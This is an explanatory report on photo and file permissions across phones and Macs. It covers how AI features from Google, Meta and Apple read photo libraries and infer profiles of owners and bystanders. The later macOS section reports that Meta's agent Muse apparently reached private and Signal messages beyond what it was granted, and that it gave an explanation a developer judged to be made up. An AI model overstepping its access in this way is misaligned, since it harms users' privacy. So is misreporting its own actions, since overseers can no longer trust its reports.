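# Photo and File Permissions for AI Features on Personal Devices

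## How phones grant access to photos, and what a profile is

Photo permissions are settings that let a phone's owner decide which software may read the photos on the device. Apple's iOS and Google's Android, which run on nearly all phones, both base these permissions on files, so the owner can let an app read all photos, some or none. An access grant is one such permission, covering one piece of software and one kind of data. File permissions suit apps that display, copy or send photos. They are much less clearly suited to the many apps that now also run AI models over photos, because the models draw conclusions about the owner and other people in the pictures.

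Suppose a phone holds about 700 photos. Most show family, friends and holidays, but a few dozen are screenshots, some are receipts, and one is of a doctor's letter. Three programs on the phone use these photos. A messaging app needs one photo at a time, when the owner sends it to a friend. A backup service copies the library to a server, so it needs all 700 photos and every photo the owner takes afterwards. The phone maker's own gallery also reads all 700, although the owner never granted it access.

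### The sandbox and the prompt

By default, an app can read little besides its own files. Security engineers call this restriction a sandbox. Android builds its sandbox on Linux, the system underneath it, which has long kept the users of a shared computer out of one another's files. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox*, Android gives every app its own user ID, so the kernel (the core of the operating system) separates two apps much as it would separate two people with accounts on one machine. On an iPhone, each third-party app gets its own home directory and has to use services that iOS provides to reach anything outside it, according to Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS*.

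People want to use the same pictures in many apps, so the operating system provides a way through this wall. When an app first asks for photos, a dialog called a permission prompt appears, and the owner has to answer it. Apple's *Protecting app access to user data* lists contacts, calendars, the camera and the microphone among the other things an iPhone protects this way. The operating system draws the dialog itself because a dishonest app could otherwise show the owner one question and record the answer to another.

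iOS requires developers to give a reason for requesting access and shows it in the dialog, while Android lets them decide whether to give one. Both prompts name a type of data but not what an app can infer from it. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026) points out that an app that receives a photo can also draw whatever conclusions about the phone's owner the photo supports, and that the owner may not realise this.

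### Four levels of access

The owner can answer the prompt in more ways than yes or no. MacRumors lists four settings for an iPhone app, and Google describes close equivalents for Android. The settings apply to the library of 700 photos as follows.

| Level | iPhone setting | Android equivalent | What the app can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Access denied | No photos, except, on Android, those the app made itself |
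| Add only | Add Photos Only | No permission needed | Nothing further, but the app can save new pictures to the library |
| Selected photos | Limited Access | Selected Photos Access | The photos the owner has picked out |
| All photos | Full Access | Full access | All 700, and later ones as the owner takes them |

The last level covers more than many people would guess. On an iPhone, full access includes the photos in the hidden album, even if the owner has locked it, according to Apple's *Photos & Privacy*. On Android, the image collection that an app can ask to read includes screenshots as well as photographs, according to Google's *Access media files from shared storage*. The same permission therefore covers a picture of a beach and a screenshot of a bank statement.

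Two other mechanisms reduce how often an app has to ask for permission. The system photo picker is a selection screen that the operating system runs separately from the app, so the app receives only the photos the owner taps and needs no permission. Android's scoped storage lets an app use its own folder and the media it created without permission, but requires permission for media from other apps.

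The messaging app needs only the picker. In Apple's 2020 developer session *Handle the Limited Photos Library in your app*, the engineer Matt Dickoff said that most apps don't need to ask for access to the library, and gave sending photos in a message as an example. Dickoff said that apps for backing up, browsing or editing photos do need full access. Google (2025) similarly restricts broad photo permissions in its app store to apps that cannot work without them, typically galleries and photo managers.

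Still, an app gets whatever level of access the owner grants, even when the task needs less. A messaging app that uses the picker can read one photo out of the 700. If the same app asks for the whole library and the owner agrees, it can read the doctor's letter too, though the owner only wanted to send a picture of a cake. Taking the access back later helps only in part. An Android app's access through the picker ends by default when the app stops or the phone restarts, according to Google's *Photo picker* guidance for developers, but any copy the app has already sent to a server stays there.

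### What comes with a photo

A photo file usually contains metadata that records when the owner took the photo, with what device and, if the camera had access to location, where. On an iPhone, an app with access to a photo can also read its metadata, including location, although an owner who sends a photo from the gallery's own sharing menu can leave the location out. On Android, an app under scoped storage can't read a photo's location unless it obtains a separate permission. Google's instructions require no additional permission to read where a video was recorded. Android's picker used to remove the location from every photo it gave an app. Since an update in August 2026, an app can have the picker ask the owner whether to include the location, and the picker remembers the answer for that app, according to Android Authority's *Google is giving you more control over your shared photo location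 data* (2026).

Photo metadata can reveal personal details even if no software analyzes the images. Radway and colleagues wrote a test app that sorted photos by their recorded locations. It treated the most frequent location as the owner's probable home, and the places farthest from it as holidays or other notable events. This rule is crude but needs no AI model, and across 700 photos it would often be right.

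Software then derives more from the pictures themselves. It can write captions, which are short descriptions of what is happening in a photo, and recognise words in an image, which turns the photographed letter and the receipts into searchable text. Once a program has the captions and text, it may no longer need the image to answer a question about it.

A face group is a set of photos that software has judged to show the same person. Google's *Set up and manage your face groups* describes how Google Photos makes one. The software first detects whether a photo contains a face. It then turns each face into a numerical representation called a face model and uses the models to estimate whether two images show the same face. It groups photos that very probably show the same person, and the owner can add a name to the group. When a face is not visible, the software may use clothing and how close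 together in time the photos were taken, so a group can include photos of someone with their back to the camera. Google notes that some jurisdictions may count face models as biometric data, the legal category that also covers fingerprints. Most of the people in the groups do not own the phone, and no prompt asked for their permission.

Photo search can use embeddings, which Apple engineers define as fixed-length lists of numbers that retain meaning. A model converts each photo, or part of one, into such a list, so that pictures of similar things get similar lists. A common way to measure similarity is to treat two lists as arrows and take the cosine of the angle between them. The result is close to 1 for two photos of the same bridge and close to 0 for a bridge and a birthday cake. If a second model converts words into lists of the same length, a search for "bridge" only has to find the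 photos whose lists are nearest to the word's list. The owner doesn't have to type any labels, and the photo files do not change.

Software can store captions, recognised text, face models and embeddings separately from the photos they came from, so a program that has lost access to a photo may still have its caption.

### From photos to a profile

Suppose the 700 photos include these three. The first, taken at ten to nine on a Tuesday, shows a mug on a desk, with a railway bridge visible through the window behind it. The second shows the owner's coat in the hall at home, with a green lanyard hanging out of the pocket. The third shows a dozen people at a charity run in shirts with a company's name on them, and two of the people are wearing the same kind of green lanyard.

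No one could identify the owner's employer from any one of these photos. The mug suggests an office near a bridge, the lanyard suggests a job that issues passes, and the owner may simply have stopped to watch the run. But a program with access to all three can match the lanyards, find that the company has an office beside that bridge, and conclude that the owner works there. An owner deciding photo by photo what to share would have had no reason to withhold any of them.

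An inference is a conclusion like this one, about something not recorded in the data about a person. It can be wrong. The owner might be a contractor, or the lanyard might belong to the owner's husband. PRIVA-SEE, a system that Radway and colleagues built, wrongly inferred from photos of a person beside a horse that the phone's owner had a personal connection to a horse, perhaps as its owner or a frequent rider. The person in the photos was the phone owner's daughter.

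PRIVA-SEE also shows how a company might automate the process. The researchers had 465 volunteers install an app that asked for access to photos, contacts, calendars and location. The app uploaded at most ten photos from each phone, favouring screenshots, photos marked as favourites, and photos in folders with words like "private" in their names. AI models on a server then drafted inferences from each kind of data separately, and a further stage selected the drafts most likely to be sensitive, specific and accurate. Of the resulting inferences, 9.6% concerned employment. That figure covers all the kinds of data together, so it does not show how often photos alone reveal a person's job, but it does show that the lanyard case is plausible.

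A profile is a set of stated or inferred facts about one person, formed when software keeps such conclusions together. Unlike a search index, which helps the owner find pictures of dogs, a profile records whether the owner has a dog. For the owner of the 700 photos, it might include an employer, a home district, a daughter who rides and a recent medical appointment, with some of these facts taken from captions and metadata and some from names the owner typed in. If the owner later deletes the photo of the mug, the employer stays in the profile unless the software also removes conclusions whose evidence has been deleted.

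Google Photos also produces profiles of this kind, as advertisers do. Google calls the results "inferences", and its *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub* gives examples that include the ages and locations of the people in an owner's top face groups, and insights about the owner's life. Some of that information is about friends and relatives but is held in the owner's account.

### Three kinds of software

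The sandbox and the prompt apply fully only to third-party apps, which come from companies other than the phone's maker. The messaging app, for example, starts with no access and must request it, and the owner can change the answer in the settings.

Apple's system apps get much of their access from entitlements, which are privileges signed into the program that don't require the owner's approval. The iPhone's Photos app identifies people and classifies scenes across the library. It combines the results with information about the people the owner often writes to in Messages, family relationships and home and work addresses in Contacts, and important dates in the calendar. A third-party app would need separate grants for contacts and the calendar, and Apple's list of data that an app can request does not include Messages. Apple states that this analysis runs on the phone and that the company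 does not access the photos. These protections are substantial if they hold, but they are Apple's decisions about how its software works rather than choices the owner made in a prompt.

The cloud backup service starts as a third-party app, so the phone's permission prompt governs it when the owner installs it. Once the app has uploaded the 700 photos, the company has a second library on its servers, which the phone's permissions don't control. If the owner then sets the app to "None", new uploads stop, but the existing copy stays until somebody deletes it. What the company does with that copy depends on its policies and the owner's account settings. For example, to delete the face models in Google Photos, the owner has to turn off face grouping in the service's settings. If the owner connects Google Photos to another Google service, that service's policies apply to the media and related insights.

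One company can be in more than one of these positions. Apple makes the iPhone's gallery and, for people who use iCloud Photos, also stores the library on its servers. Google Photos is both the everyday gallery on many Android phones and a cloud service. The owner sees one app, but different rules apply depending on which copy of a photo the software reads.

### What a grant could limit

The photo prompt lets the owner choose which photos an app may read, and so far this choice has mostly determined the granularity of a grant, meaning how finely the owner can limit it. A grant for the backup service could also limit where the software processes the photos, so that any analysis ran on the phone and the server only stored files that the company could not open. It could limit the purpose, so that the service could copy and restore the library but not use it to choose advertisements. Some limits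 could apply to the use itself, whatever the owner had agreed to. For example, a law or an app store's rules might forbid any company to infer a person's health or religion from a photo library.

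## What current AI photo features read and what users approve

Google, Meta and Apple offer AI features that read an owner's photo library, or whatever part of it they can access. Google first asks which of its services may use the library, and Meta first asks whether it may process photos on its servers. Apple doesn't ask, because the analysis is built into the iPhone's own gallery. The table compares four of these features as of December 2026.

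| | Ask Photos (Google) | Personal Intelligence (Google) | Camera roll suggestions (Facebook) | Photos (Apple) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it reads | The backed-up library, names of face groups, account information | The same library, plus Gmail, search history and other services | Photos on the phone that Facebook has permission to read | The library, plus data from Messages, Contacts and Calendar |
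| Where it runs | Google's servers | Google's servers | Meta's servers | The phone, except for part of landmark search |
| What the owner approves | A welcome screen | A list of services to connect | The phone's prompt, then "cloud processing" | Nothing |
| Default | Off | Off | Off | On |
| What the owner can exclude | Photos not backed up | Whole services, or single chats | Photos outside a limited selection | Landmark search |
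| What remains afterwards | Saved facts and feedback reports | Chats, for 18 months by default | Uploads, under Meta's privacy policy | Names and faces, on the owner's devices |

### Ask Photos

Ask Photos is a search tool in Google Photos that finds pictures and answers questions. It uses Gemini, Google's family of vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. If an owner asks what they ate on a trip to Barcelona, Gemini looks through the likely photos for an answer. According to Google's *Use Ask Photos for photos, information & assistance*, the tool works only with images that the owner has backed up, so it reads the copies in the owner's account rather than the files on the phone.

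Google leaves the feature off until the owner taps "Try now" on a welcome screen. Owners who decline keep the older search, but a banner offering the new one stays at the top of the search tab. Owners who accept must confirm which face group is their own to finish the set-up. Google also invites them to name other people in the pictures and choose a relationship for each, such as "Mom" or "Spouse", but they can skip this step. The people they name are bystanders, meaning people who appear in someone else's photos without being asked about it. Each label gives Gemini a fact about a bystander that it would otherwise have to infer.

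In the settings, the owner can turn off only Ask Photos or all Gemini features in Google Photos. Google's instructions don't describe a way to exclude a particular album, person or year from Ask Photos.

Ask Photos has a "Remember List" of facts the owner has told it to remember, and the owner can delete them one by one. Human reviewers may read the questions the owner types, unless the owner opts out. Google first unlinks the questions from the owner's account, and it doesn't give reviewers the answers or the photos.

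Feedback reports contain much more. According to Google, if an owner complains about a wrong answer, the report includes the conversation and a list of the photos the software analyzed, with their times, places, faces and sometimes an AI-written description. It also includes estimated information about the face groups involved. Reviewers don't see the photos unless the owner attaches a screenshot showing them, but a good description of the doctor's letter would reveal most of what the owner might want to hide.

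### Connecting the library to Gemini and Search

Personal Intelligence is an option that lets the Gemini chatbot use a person's photo library outside Google Photos. Google launched it in the United States in January 2026. With the option on, Gemini can combine photos with Gmail, YouTube and search history. Gemini could already retrieve items from these services, as Fortune (2026) reported, but now it could also reason across them.

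In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026), a Google vice president, described being at a tyre shop to buy tyres for the family minivan and not knowing its number plate. Gemini read the plate from a photo. It also suggested all-weather tyres after inferring the family's driving habits from several photos of road trips to Oklahoma. Woodward noted that such inferences can be wrong. Gemini might see hundreds of photos of someone at a golf course and conclude that they love golf, when they are there because their son plays.

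According to Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps*, Gemini can use the photo library to infer the owner's interests, their relationships to people in the photos, and where the owner has been. It infers where the owner has been by matching their face with the time and location of each picture. Google warns that the data may touch on race, religion and health. Woodward wrote that Gemini tries to avoid making unprompted assumptions about sensitive matters such as health, but will discuss them if the owner asks.

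To turn the feature on, the owner chooses between "Connect all", "Choose apps" and "Don't connect". According to Google's instructions, an owner who wants to connect Photos must also switch on face groups, say which face is theirs, and let Google estimate the location of photos that lack one. So someone who had kept these functions off has to let Google derive more information from their photo library before Gemini will use it.

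This permission covers Google Photos as a whole. The owner of the 700 photos can choose whether to connect it to Gemini, and can turn personalisation off for a single chat, though it comes back on in the next one. Google's instructions include no setting for excluding only certain photos, such as the doctor's letter, every picture of the owner's daughter, or those from the years of a former marriage. The owner can delete a picture from Google Photos, but Gemini may take days to reflect the change.

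Search needs a separate connection to Photos. Once the owner makes it, Google permits all its "Search services" to use the library, including Maps, Shopping, News, Flights, Hotels and Translate. The owner can't give Search the photos and withhold them from Shopping. Sattelberg (2026) reported in *Google will target ads based on Gmail, Photos data* that the connection can also affect which advertisements the owner sees. Google keeps adding to what Search can combine with the photos, and in November 2026 it let owners connect Google Wallet, Drive and the Gemini app, according to Stein (2026) in *A more tailored Google Search that's uniquely yours*.

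Google keeps Gemini chats, including any information drawn from the photo library, for 18 months unless the owner picks another period. If a human reviewer has read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years even if the owner deletes their own copy, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). Disconnecting Photos does not delete any of this data. To remove something Gemini learned from a photo, the owner has to disconnect the service and delete every chat that mentions it. Some users can also open a "memory summary", the closest thing in these products to a view of one's own profile, and correct or delete what Gemini has inferred about them.

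An AI feature can also regain access to a photo library without the owner making a new decision about photos. Gemini can use Photos only while a setting called "Keep activity" is on, so turning that setting off also cuts off its access to the library. If the owner later turns the setting back on, perhaps only to save their chats, Gemini regains access to the services they had connected before.

### Where owners can connect Google Photos

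Reports differ on which countries have these features, mainly because Google released several related features at different times. In June 2026, Google's *Search for your photos, videos & more with Gemini Apps* listed about 100 countries and territories where people could connect Google Photos to Gemini. The list included Japan, India, Brazil and most of the United States, but not Canada, the United Kingdom or any country in the European Union.

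The confusion over Japan probably comes from a feature that generates new images from the owner's photos. Jetstream reported that Japan received all of Google's April 2026 additions to Gemini except that one. An owner in Japan could therefore have Gemini search their photos but not generate images from them.

Google's own pages conflict on whether people in Malaysia can connect Photos. Google (2026) presented it as one of the services they could connect, but Malaysia was not on the June list. Australia was on the list, but a copy of Google's April announcement on traeai excluded it from the international release of Personal Intelligence. Both could be true, since the list also covers simple photo search in Gemini, which Google offers separately from personalisation.

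### From reading photos to changing them

In April 2026, Google added image generation from a connected photo library to Gemini, using the image model Nano Banana 2. According to heise's *Google Photos & Nano Banana 2*, the software uses the names the owner has attached to relatives and pets to find reference pictures of them. The owner can check which photos it used and choose others. The feature was at first only for paying subscribers in the United States, but Sharon (2026) announced in June that all eligible users there could use it for free.

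Both accounts describe the Personal Intelligence connection as the owner's permission for this, and neither mentions any further permission. Someone who connected their library in January to look up a number plate could apparently use the same permission in April to have Gemini draw their children. Google had been more careful at the January launch. Woodward explained in a footnote that anyone who started setting up Personal Intelligence lost their older, more limited connections to Gemini and had to choose again.

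In September 2026 Google gave Gemini Spark (called "Tasks in Gemini" by October) access to the Google Photos library. Spark is an AI agent, software that carries out a series of steps towards a goal. It can pick the best 15 pictures from a holiday, brighten the beach shots, put them in a shared album and draft an email with the link. It can also copy text from photographed documents and use it in other Google services. 9to5Google's *Gemini Spark rolling out Google Photos control for automated editing* reports that the agent leaves the original photo unchanged by editing a copy, keeps new albums private by default, and asks before it shares an album or sends an email.

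The agent depends on the same kind of connection as the chatbot. Lacsina reports in *Too many photos on your phone?* that owners must connect Google Photos to Gemini before the agent can work on their libraries, and that Google restricted the first release to adult subscribers in the United States. As recently as June, Google's help page listed making albums among the things Gemini could not do in a gallery. An owner who connected Photos that month was approving software that could find pictures, but three months later, software using the same kind of connection could rearrange and send them.

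Agents can also work when the owner isn't watching. Gangwar (2026), in *Google Photos makes finding and editing photos dead simple with Gemini Spark*, suggests asking the agent to find the best pictures of the owner's children every weekend and send them to the family. A request like this gives the agent ongoing permission to use photos that haven't been taken yet. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* warns that an owner who is offline may be unable to stop a scheduled task from taking unintended actions. It advises people not to schedule tasks that use information they find sensitive, which is hard to reconcile with a feature that searches a family's photos.

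The agent runs some of its work on a remote computer, where Google saves code and other material that can include sensitive data from connected services. Turning the agent off deletes this saved material, but not the tasks or any files the agent created.

Google may build similar abilities into Ask Photos. Siddiqui and AssembleDebug (2026), in *Google Photos could finally learn to do your photo chores*, found an unannounced version in the app's code and activated it. They asked it to enhance two pictures of a dog and put them in a new album. The software reviewed 200 search results, edited two photos and waited for approval before saving anything. The owner's approval concerned the two edited photos and came after the software had already reviewed the other results.

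### Facebook's two permissions

If an owner has never posted or backed up a picture, a company has to get it from the phone. Facebook's camera roll suggestions do this, and they need two permissions. The owner first answers the phone's permission prompt, as with any third-party app. Facebook then asks in its own dialog to turn on "cloud processing".

Meta, which owns Facebook, tested this feature in June 2025. *New Meta AI Feature Raises Photo Privacy Concerns* (Farfan, 2025) reports that some people saw the dialog when they tried to post a Story. The dialog offered collages, restyled pictures, and groups of photos from birthdays or graduations. Owners who tapped "Allow" also accepted Meta's AI terms and agreed that its AI could analyse facial features in the pictures. Meta released the feature more widely in October 2025, in the United States and Canada, and planned tests in other countries.

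The phone's prompt lets Facebook read photos, while the second dialog starts a continuing upload. PPC Land quotes Meta as saying it will select and upload media "on an ongoing basis, based on info like time, location or themes". The owner approves this rule without seeing which pictures it will pick, and the rule also applies to later photos. The three photos that together revealed an employer in the earlier example could all go to Meta's servers this way without the owner choosing any of them. The feature also sorts screenshots and receipts from more memorable pictures, so it has to examine those images in some way even if it never suggests posting them.

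The feature stays off unless the owner agrees, and they can turn it off later. Only the owner sees the suggestions. Meta states that it doesn't improve its AI with these photos unless the owner edits them with its AI tools or shares them. It refers people to its general privacy policy for how long it keeps the uploads. PPC Land also reports that the owner can choose which folders Facebook may use. That would be finer control than Google offers, but PPC Land doesn't attribute the claim to Meta, so it is weak evidence that the setting exists.

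Neither Farfan nor PPC Land reports how the feature behaves when the owner has given Facebook limited access on the phone, but the operating system still restricts which photos Facebook can read. If the owner has selected 12 of the 700 photos, Facebook can't read the other 688 from the phone, even if the owner agrees to cloud processing. Facebook might make poor suggestions from 12 photos, or decline to make any. Either way, the doctor's letter stays on the phone unless the owner selected it. The phone's setting is still a strong control for pictures that exist nowhere else.

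### Apple's gallery

Apple's Photos app analyses the library without either kind of prompt. It recognises people, scenes and pets, classifies sounds and judges the quality of each picture, according to Apple's *Photos & Privacy*. It also uses a record of which photos the owner has edited or sent to others, along with the data from Messages, Contacts and Calendar described earlier. It uses all this to build albums of people, pick photos to feature and suggest whom to share them with. The analysis runs on the phone itself, which is called on-device processing.

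Enhanced Visual Search, which lets owners find photos by landmark, runs partly on Apple's servers. The phone compares places in the pictures with an index there, using encryption that Apple says keeps it from learning what the pictures show. Owners who don't want this have to turn it off in the settings. They can also remove the location from individual photos. Apple describes no option to exclude a chosen album, person or period from the rest of the analysis.

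Faces and the names an owner gives them appear on all the owner's devices that use iCloud. Apple's December 2025 description covers the Photos app, but not Siri or the phone's other AI features.

Apple's Photos app combines pictures with other personal data much as Google's Personal Intelligence does, but Apple gives the owner fewer choices than Google does.

### Photos that are already in an account

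Third-party apps, such as Facebook or Google Photos on an iPhone, can still request access to the whole photo library. The important issue for AI features is what the company can do with a backed-up copy years later.

Suppose the owner of the 700 photos installed Google Photos on an iPhone in 2019 and gave it full access. The app backed up the whole library, including the doctor's letter. In 2024 the owner became more cautious and set the app's photo access to "None". In 2026 they open Gemini in a web browser on a computer and connect Google Photos to get help with a holiday. Gemini can now use the backed-up letter without any prompt appearing on the phone, even if the phone is switched off.

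The phone's permission governs what an app reads from the device, but Gemini is reading from the account. On an Android phone, Gemini runs inside the Google app, and the owner uses the phone's settings to choose whether that app may use the camera, microphone, contacts or location. The owner controls Gemini's access to Google Photos separately, in the settings for connected apps. Someone who checked the phone's list of apps with photo access would therefore not learn that Gemini can read the backed-up library.

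Woodward presents this arrangement as good for privacy because the photos are already at Google, so the owner doesn't have to send sensitive data to another company to get a personal assistant. That is a fair point against services that would need a new upload, since somebody could misuse or lose the extra copy. But the phone would also have shown a permission prompt before that upload. When the photos are already on the server, the company alone decides whether to ask again before using them for something new.

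Google asked before connecting old libraries to Gemini, and it left the connection off by default. The owner in the example therefore had a choice in 2026, but less control than a phone offers. An iPhone would have let them limit an app to 12 pictures, while their Google account only let them connect the library or not, separately for Gemini and for Search. Gemini and Search also keep separate histories, so an owner who regrets connecting both has to disconnect Photos from each and then delete the saved activity in both places.

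## The case for limiting which photos an app can see

The main reason to limit access photo by photo is that an app can't analyse, leak or repurpose a photo it never received. This protection lasts even if a company later changes its policy, which is an advantage over rules about how companies may use pictures, since those work only while companies obey them.

The argument is strongest for uses that nobody has thought of yet, because limiting access works without anyone having to foresee them. The owner in the earlier example gave Google Photos the whole library in 2019, and in 2026 Gemini could read the doctor's letter. If the owner had given the app only 12 holiday pictures, Gemini would have found only those 12 in the account.

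Apple's and Google's platform teams have argued for years that apps should have limited access to people's photos. Dickoff told developers in 2020 that personal libraries had grown enormously and that people almost never want to give a third party all of theirs. Van Maaren and Aliabadi Walker (2025) make a similar case for Google in *Prioritize media privacy with Android Photo Picker and build user trust*, noting that people's files include family photos and financial documents. Google also argues that limited access benefits developers, because a company that holds less sensitive data has less to protect.

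Limiting which photos an app can see won't prevent every inference, because even a few photos can reveal a good deal, but it can still be worthwhile.

### Pickers and limited access on the iPhone

The iPhone's system photo picker includes a search box and shows the owner all 700 photos. This can be confusing, because the whole library appears on the screen although the app can't read it. Glass, a photo-sharing service that uses the picker, answers the puzzled question in its help pages, under the title *Why don’t you ask for permission to access my photos?*

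Limited access, which Apple introduced in iOS 14 in 2020, filters the results of an app's ordinary requests for photos. Apple applied it to every app that used its standard photo software, including apps already on sale, so developers couldn't avoid it by leaving their apps unchanged. The older programming interface reports full permission even when an app has only limited access, so an app that relies on it can't easily identify owners who have shared less and pester them for more.

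If the owner selects 12 photos, the app can see which of them are favourites, but it can't read the names or contents of the owner's albums, or any albums shared through iCloud. That matters because an album's name alone can be revealing. Pictures that the app saves to the library join the selection automatically.

The owner can change the selection in the phone's settings, or in the app if its developer has added a button for this. iOS also shows a prompt to keep or change the selection the first time the app reads photos after each launch, unless the developer has turned this reminder off.

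Apple has kept this basic scheme. In 2023, iOS 17 changed the request for full access to show the owner how many photos the app could read, along with a few samples.

### From scoped storage to selected photos on Android

Android reached a similar position in stages. A single storage permission once let an app read most of the files in shared storage. Google began to restrict this in 2019 with scoped storage in Android 10. Android 11 then added a separate "all files access" permission for apps such as file managers and backup tools. It covers nearly everything in shared storage, including photos, and the owner has to turn it on in a special settings page.

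Android 13 replaced the old storage permission with separate ones for images, videos and audio, and introduced the photo picker. Google has since made versions of the picker available for phones running Android 4.4 or later. The picker can also show photos the owner has backed up to a cloud service, so an app can receive one of them without connecting to the whole account.

The picker protected people only if developers chose to use it, and at first few did. Android 14 therefore let people select specific photos in the permission prompt itself. The technology site XDA Developers found the new option hidden in an early test version and noted that it would let owners select photos regardless of which method a developer preferred. Android's source code, in a copy that the e Foundation publishes, shows that the option also covers older apps, because the system treats an app that requests the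 permission for images, videos or photo locations as having requested the selected-photos permission too.

An app can later ask the owner to choose again. If it has requested only videos, the selection screen leaves photos out, as Android Developers' *Permitir acesso parcial a fotos e vídeos* explains. With Android 17, in 2026, Google let developers customise the picker, which removes one of their reasons for building their own. Google also extended the picker approach to other kinds of data, including contacts.

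### Google Play's rule

Google also controls the main store for Android apps, so it can require what it had only recommended. It announced a policy on photo and video permissions in October 2023, when the photo picker had not been widely adopted, according to 9to5Google.

The policy divides apps by how often they need photos. An app that needs them once or occasionally has to give up the broad permissions and use a system picker. Google's examples are uploading a profile picture, adding an image to a playlist and photographing a cheque for a bank. For an app to read the whole collection, its developer has to submit a declaration and pass a review by showing that the app's main purpose requires frequent or persistent access. Needing only the photos that people select doesn't count as a reason.

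Developers had until 31 October 2024 to submit the declaration to Google, and could ask for an extension to 29 January 2025. Google blocked updates to apps whose developers missed the deadline. Since 29 January 2025, it has been able to remove any app that doesn't comply with the policy. Even an approved app must make a reasonable effort to serve people who refuse broad access, for instance by offering them a picker.

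This is a stronger protection than a prompt, since a reviewer considers whether the app needs the library before any owner has to. It may still do little about AI features. Google's examples of apps that may use photos often enough to qualify include social apps, messaging apps, photo editors, image search and even QR code scanners. Facebook could plausibly qualify, and its camera roll suggestions would then need only the owner's agreement. The test is also based on how central photos are to an app, not on what the app infers from them, so a gallery app could qualify even if it builds a detailed profile of its owner.

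### Full Disk Access on the Mac

App permissions are much coarser on personal computers. A Mac app needs the owner's consent to read folders such as Documents, Downloads and Desktop, according to Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS*. But the owner can also grant it Full Disk Access, which opens files, emails, messages, browsing history and any photo library stored on the machine all at once. Backup software has good reason to request this access. Makers of AI agents now have an incentive to request it too, because one broad request is easier for them than a separate request for each kind of data, as Moren (2026) notes in *Apple is changing Full Disk Access in macOS*.

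In September 2026 Jason Aten, a columnist at the magazine *Inc.*, reported that Meta's AI agent, Muse, had read private messages on a Mac without permission. Meta denied this. In *Muse privacy and trust*, the software developer Reece (2026) describes trying to reproduce the incident. Reece wrote code to read the Mac's message database, but macOS blocked it because the app didn't have Full Disk Access. When Reece tried to reach the database through another app that had this permission, a prompt appeared, which Aten would presumably have noticed. These tests suggest that Aten had granted broad access at some point, perhaps without realising what it covered, but nobody has established what happened. Muse gave its own explanation, but Reece concluded that the agent had made it up.

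Apple announced on 2 October that Mac owners would have to take more explicit action to grant Full Disk Access (Levytam, 2026, *Apple to Require More Explicit Action for Full Disk Access on Mac*). It warned that the risks would grow as AI agents became more capable and autonomous. Moren thinks the Muse story probably prompted the announcement.

The new controls appeared in November in a test version of macOS 27.3. According to *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026), the default button when an owner adds an app is now "Choose Folders". To grant access to everything, the owner has to click "Bypass System Protections", confirm each type of data separately and enter a password.

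Apple also split a related permission that let an app control the whole computer. That single switch had allowed an app to edit photos and contacts, send email and record the screen (Hackett, 2026, *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*). An owner can now let an agent use Mail but not Messages, or require it to ask each time. However, the new rules apply only to new requests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents*), so an agent that already had access to the whole disk keeps it.

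Tsai, who also develops Mac apps, points out two gaps in the new settings. An app can't tell macOS which folders it needs, so the owner must follow written instructions and find them by hand. There is also no read-only option, so an owner can't let an agent look through a folder of family photos without also letting it delete them.

Even well-designed limits on file access leave an app other ways to reach the same information. In November, Reuters found that Meta's Muse AI could read messages from Signal, an encrypted messaging app, without connecting to it (Laurente-Ticong, 2026, *Meta Muse AI Read Signal Chats Through Android and Mac Permissions*). Muse did this through Android notifications and Mac permissions. Limits on photo access have the same weakness, since software that can record the screen can record any photo the owner opens.

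### Why search and assistants want everything

Some features lose most of their value if they can read only selected photos. People search a library for pictures they can't find, so they can't select those pictures for the app beforehand. Automatic "memories" have the same problem, as does an assistant that might be asked for a number plate one day and the name of a restaurant the next.

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *PhotoBench* that photo search also depends on much more than what the pictures show. The researchers, who work at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the phone maker OPPO, bought complete albums from people who had agreed to take part. After removing or masking the most private items, they had 3,582 photos from three albums. They used AI models to write 1,188 search queries, and human experts checked which photos matched each one.

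Some queries depended only on the picture, such as a request for red flowers. Others depended on time or place ("photos from Tokyo in 2025") or on knowing who people were ("my sister"). The researchers compared ordinary embedding search with AI agents that could also filter by date and place and look up labelled faces. The table gives the average share of correct photos that appeared in the first ten results.

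| What the query depends on | Embedding search | Agents with extra tools |
|---|---|---|
| The picture alone | 72.3% | 71.1% |
| Time or place | 7.2% | 57.9% |
| Who is in the photo | 11.7% | 75.1% |
| Both time or place and who | 12.0% | 60.2% |

The extra tools made a real difference only when the picture itself wasn't enough, and in those cases search without them almost completely failed. The researchers confirmed this by giving one agent its tools a few at a time. They scored it out of 100 with a measure that combines the share of its results that were right with the share of the right photos it found. On queries about time or place, the agent scored 2.6 with visual search alone and 54.7 once it could filter by metadata.

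More information didn't always help. On queries that combined image content, time or place, and people, the same agent did slightly better with visual search alone (35.1) than with every tool (32.5). Xu and colleagues attribute this to the agent's difficulty coordinating its tools. For instance, it discarded correct photos because one filter had missed them. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

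PhotoBench is good evidence that personal search needs dates, places and faces. It is weaker evidence about how often people need such searches, because AI models wrote the queries and the researchers designed them to be difficult. It also covers only three albums.

The study also shows why people who favour strict limits are worried. To make the albums searchable, the researchers identified each album's owner, grouped the faces, and had experts assign likely roles, such as spouse or colleague, to recurring people, based partly on who appeared together. They grouped photos taken close together in time into events and briefly summarised each one. A model then inferred why the owner had taken a picture, for example to keep a dinner receipt from a business trip. Software can't find "my sister" until it has worked out, or been told, who she is, so the information needed for this kind of search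 already makes up most of a profile of the owner.

There is also a fairness problem, because the phone maker's own features don't go through these prompts. Engadget's *iOS 27 gets new AI photo editing tools* reports, for example, that Apple's Image Playground in iOS 27 can generate pictures of several people from the owner's library. On the Mac, Viticci (2026) points out in *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared* that Apple's assistant, Siri AI, has abilities comparable to Full Disk Access but doesn't appear in the list of apps that have it. Viticci has some sympathy with the complaint that this is convenient for Apple, which can discourage people from giving rival assistants the same access, but still thinks the new controls are an improvement and might even lead more people to try agents from companies they don't fully trust.

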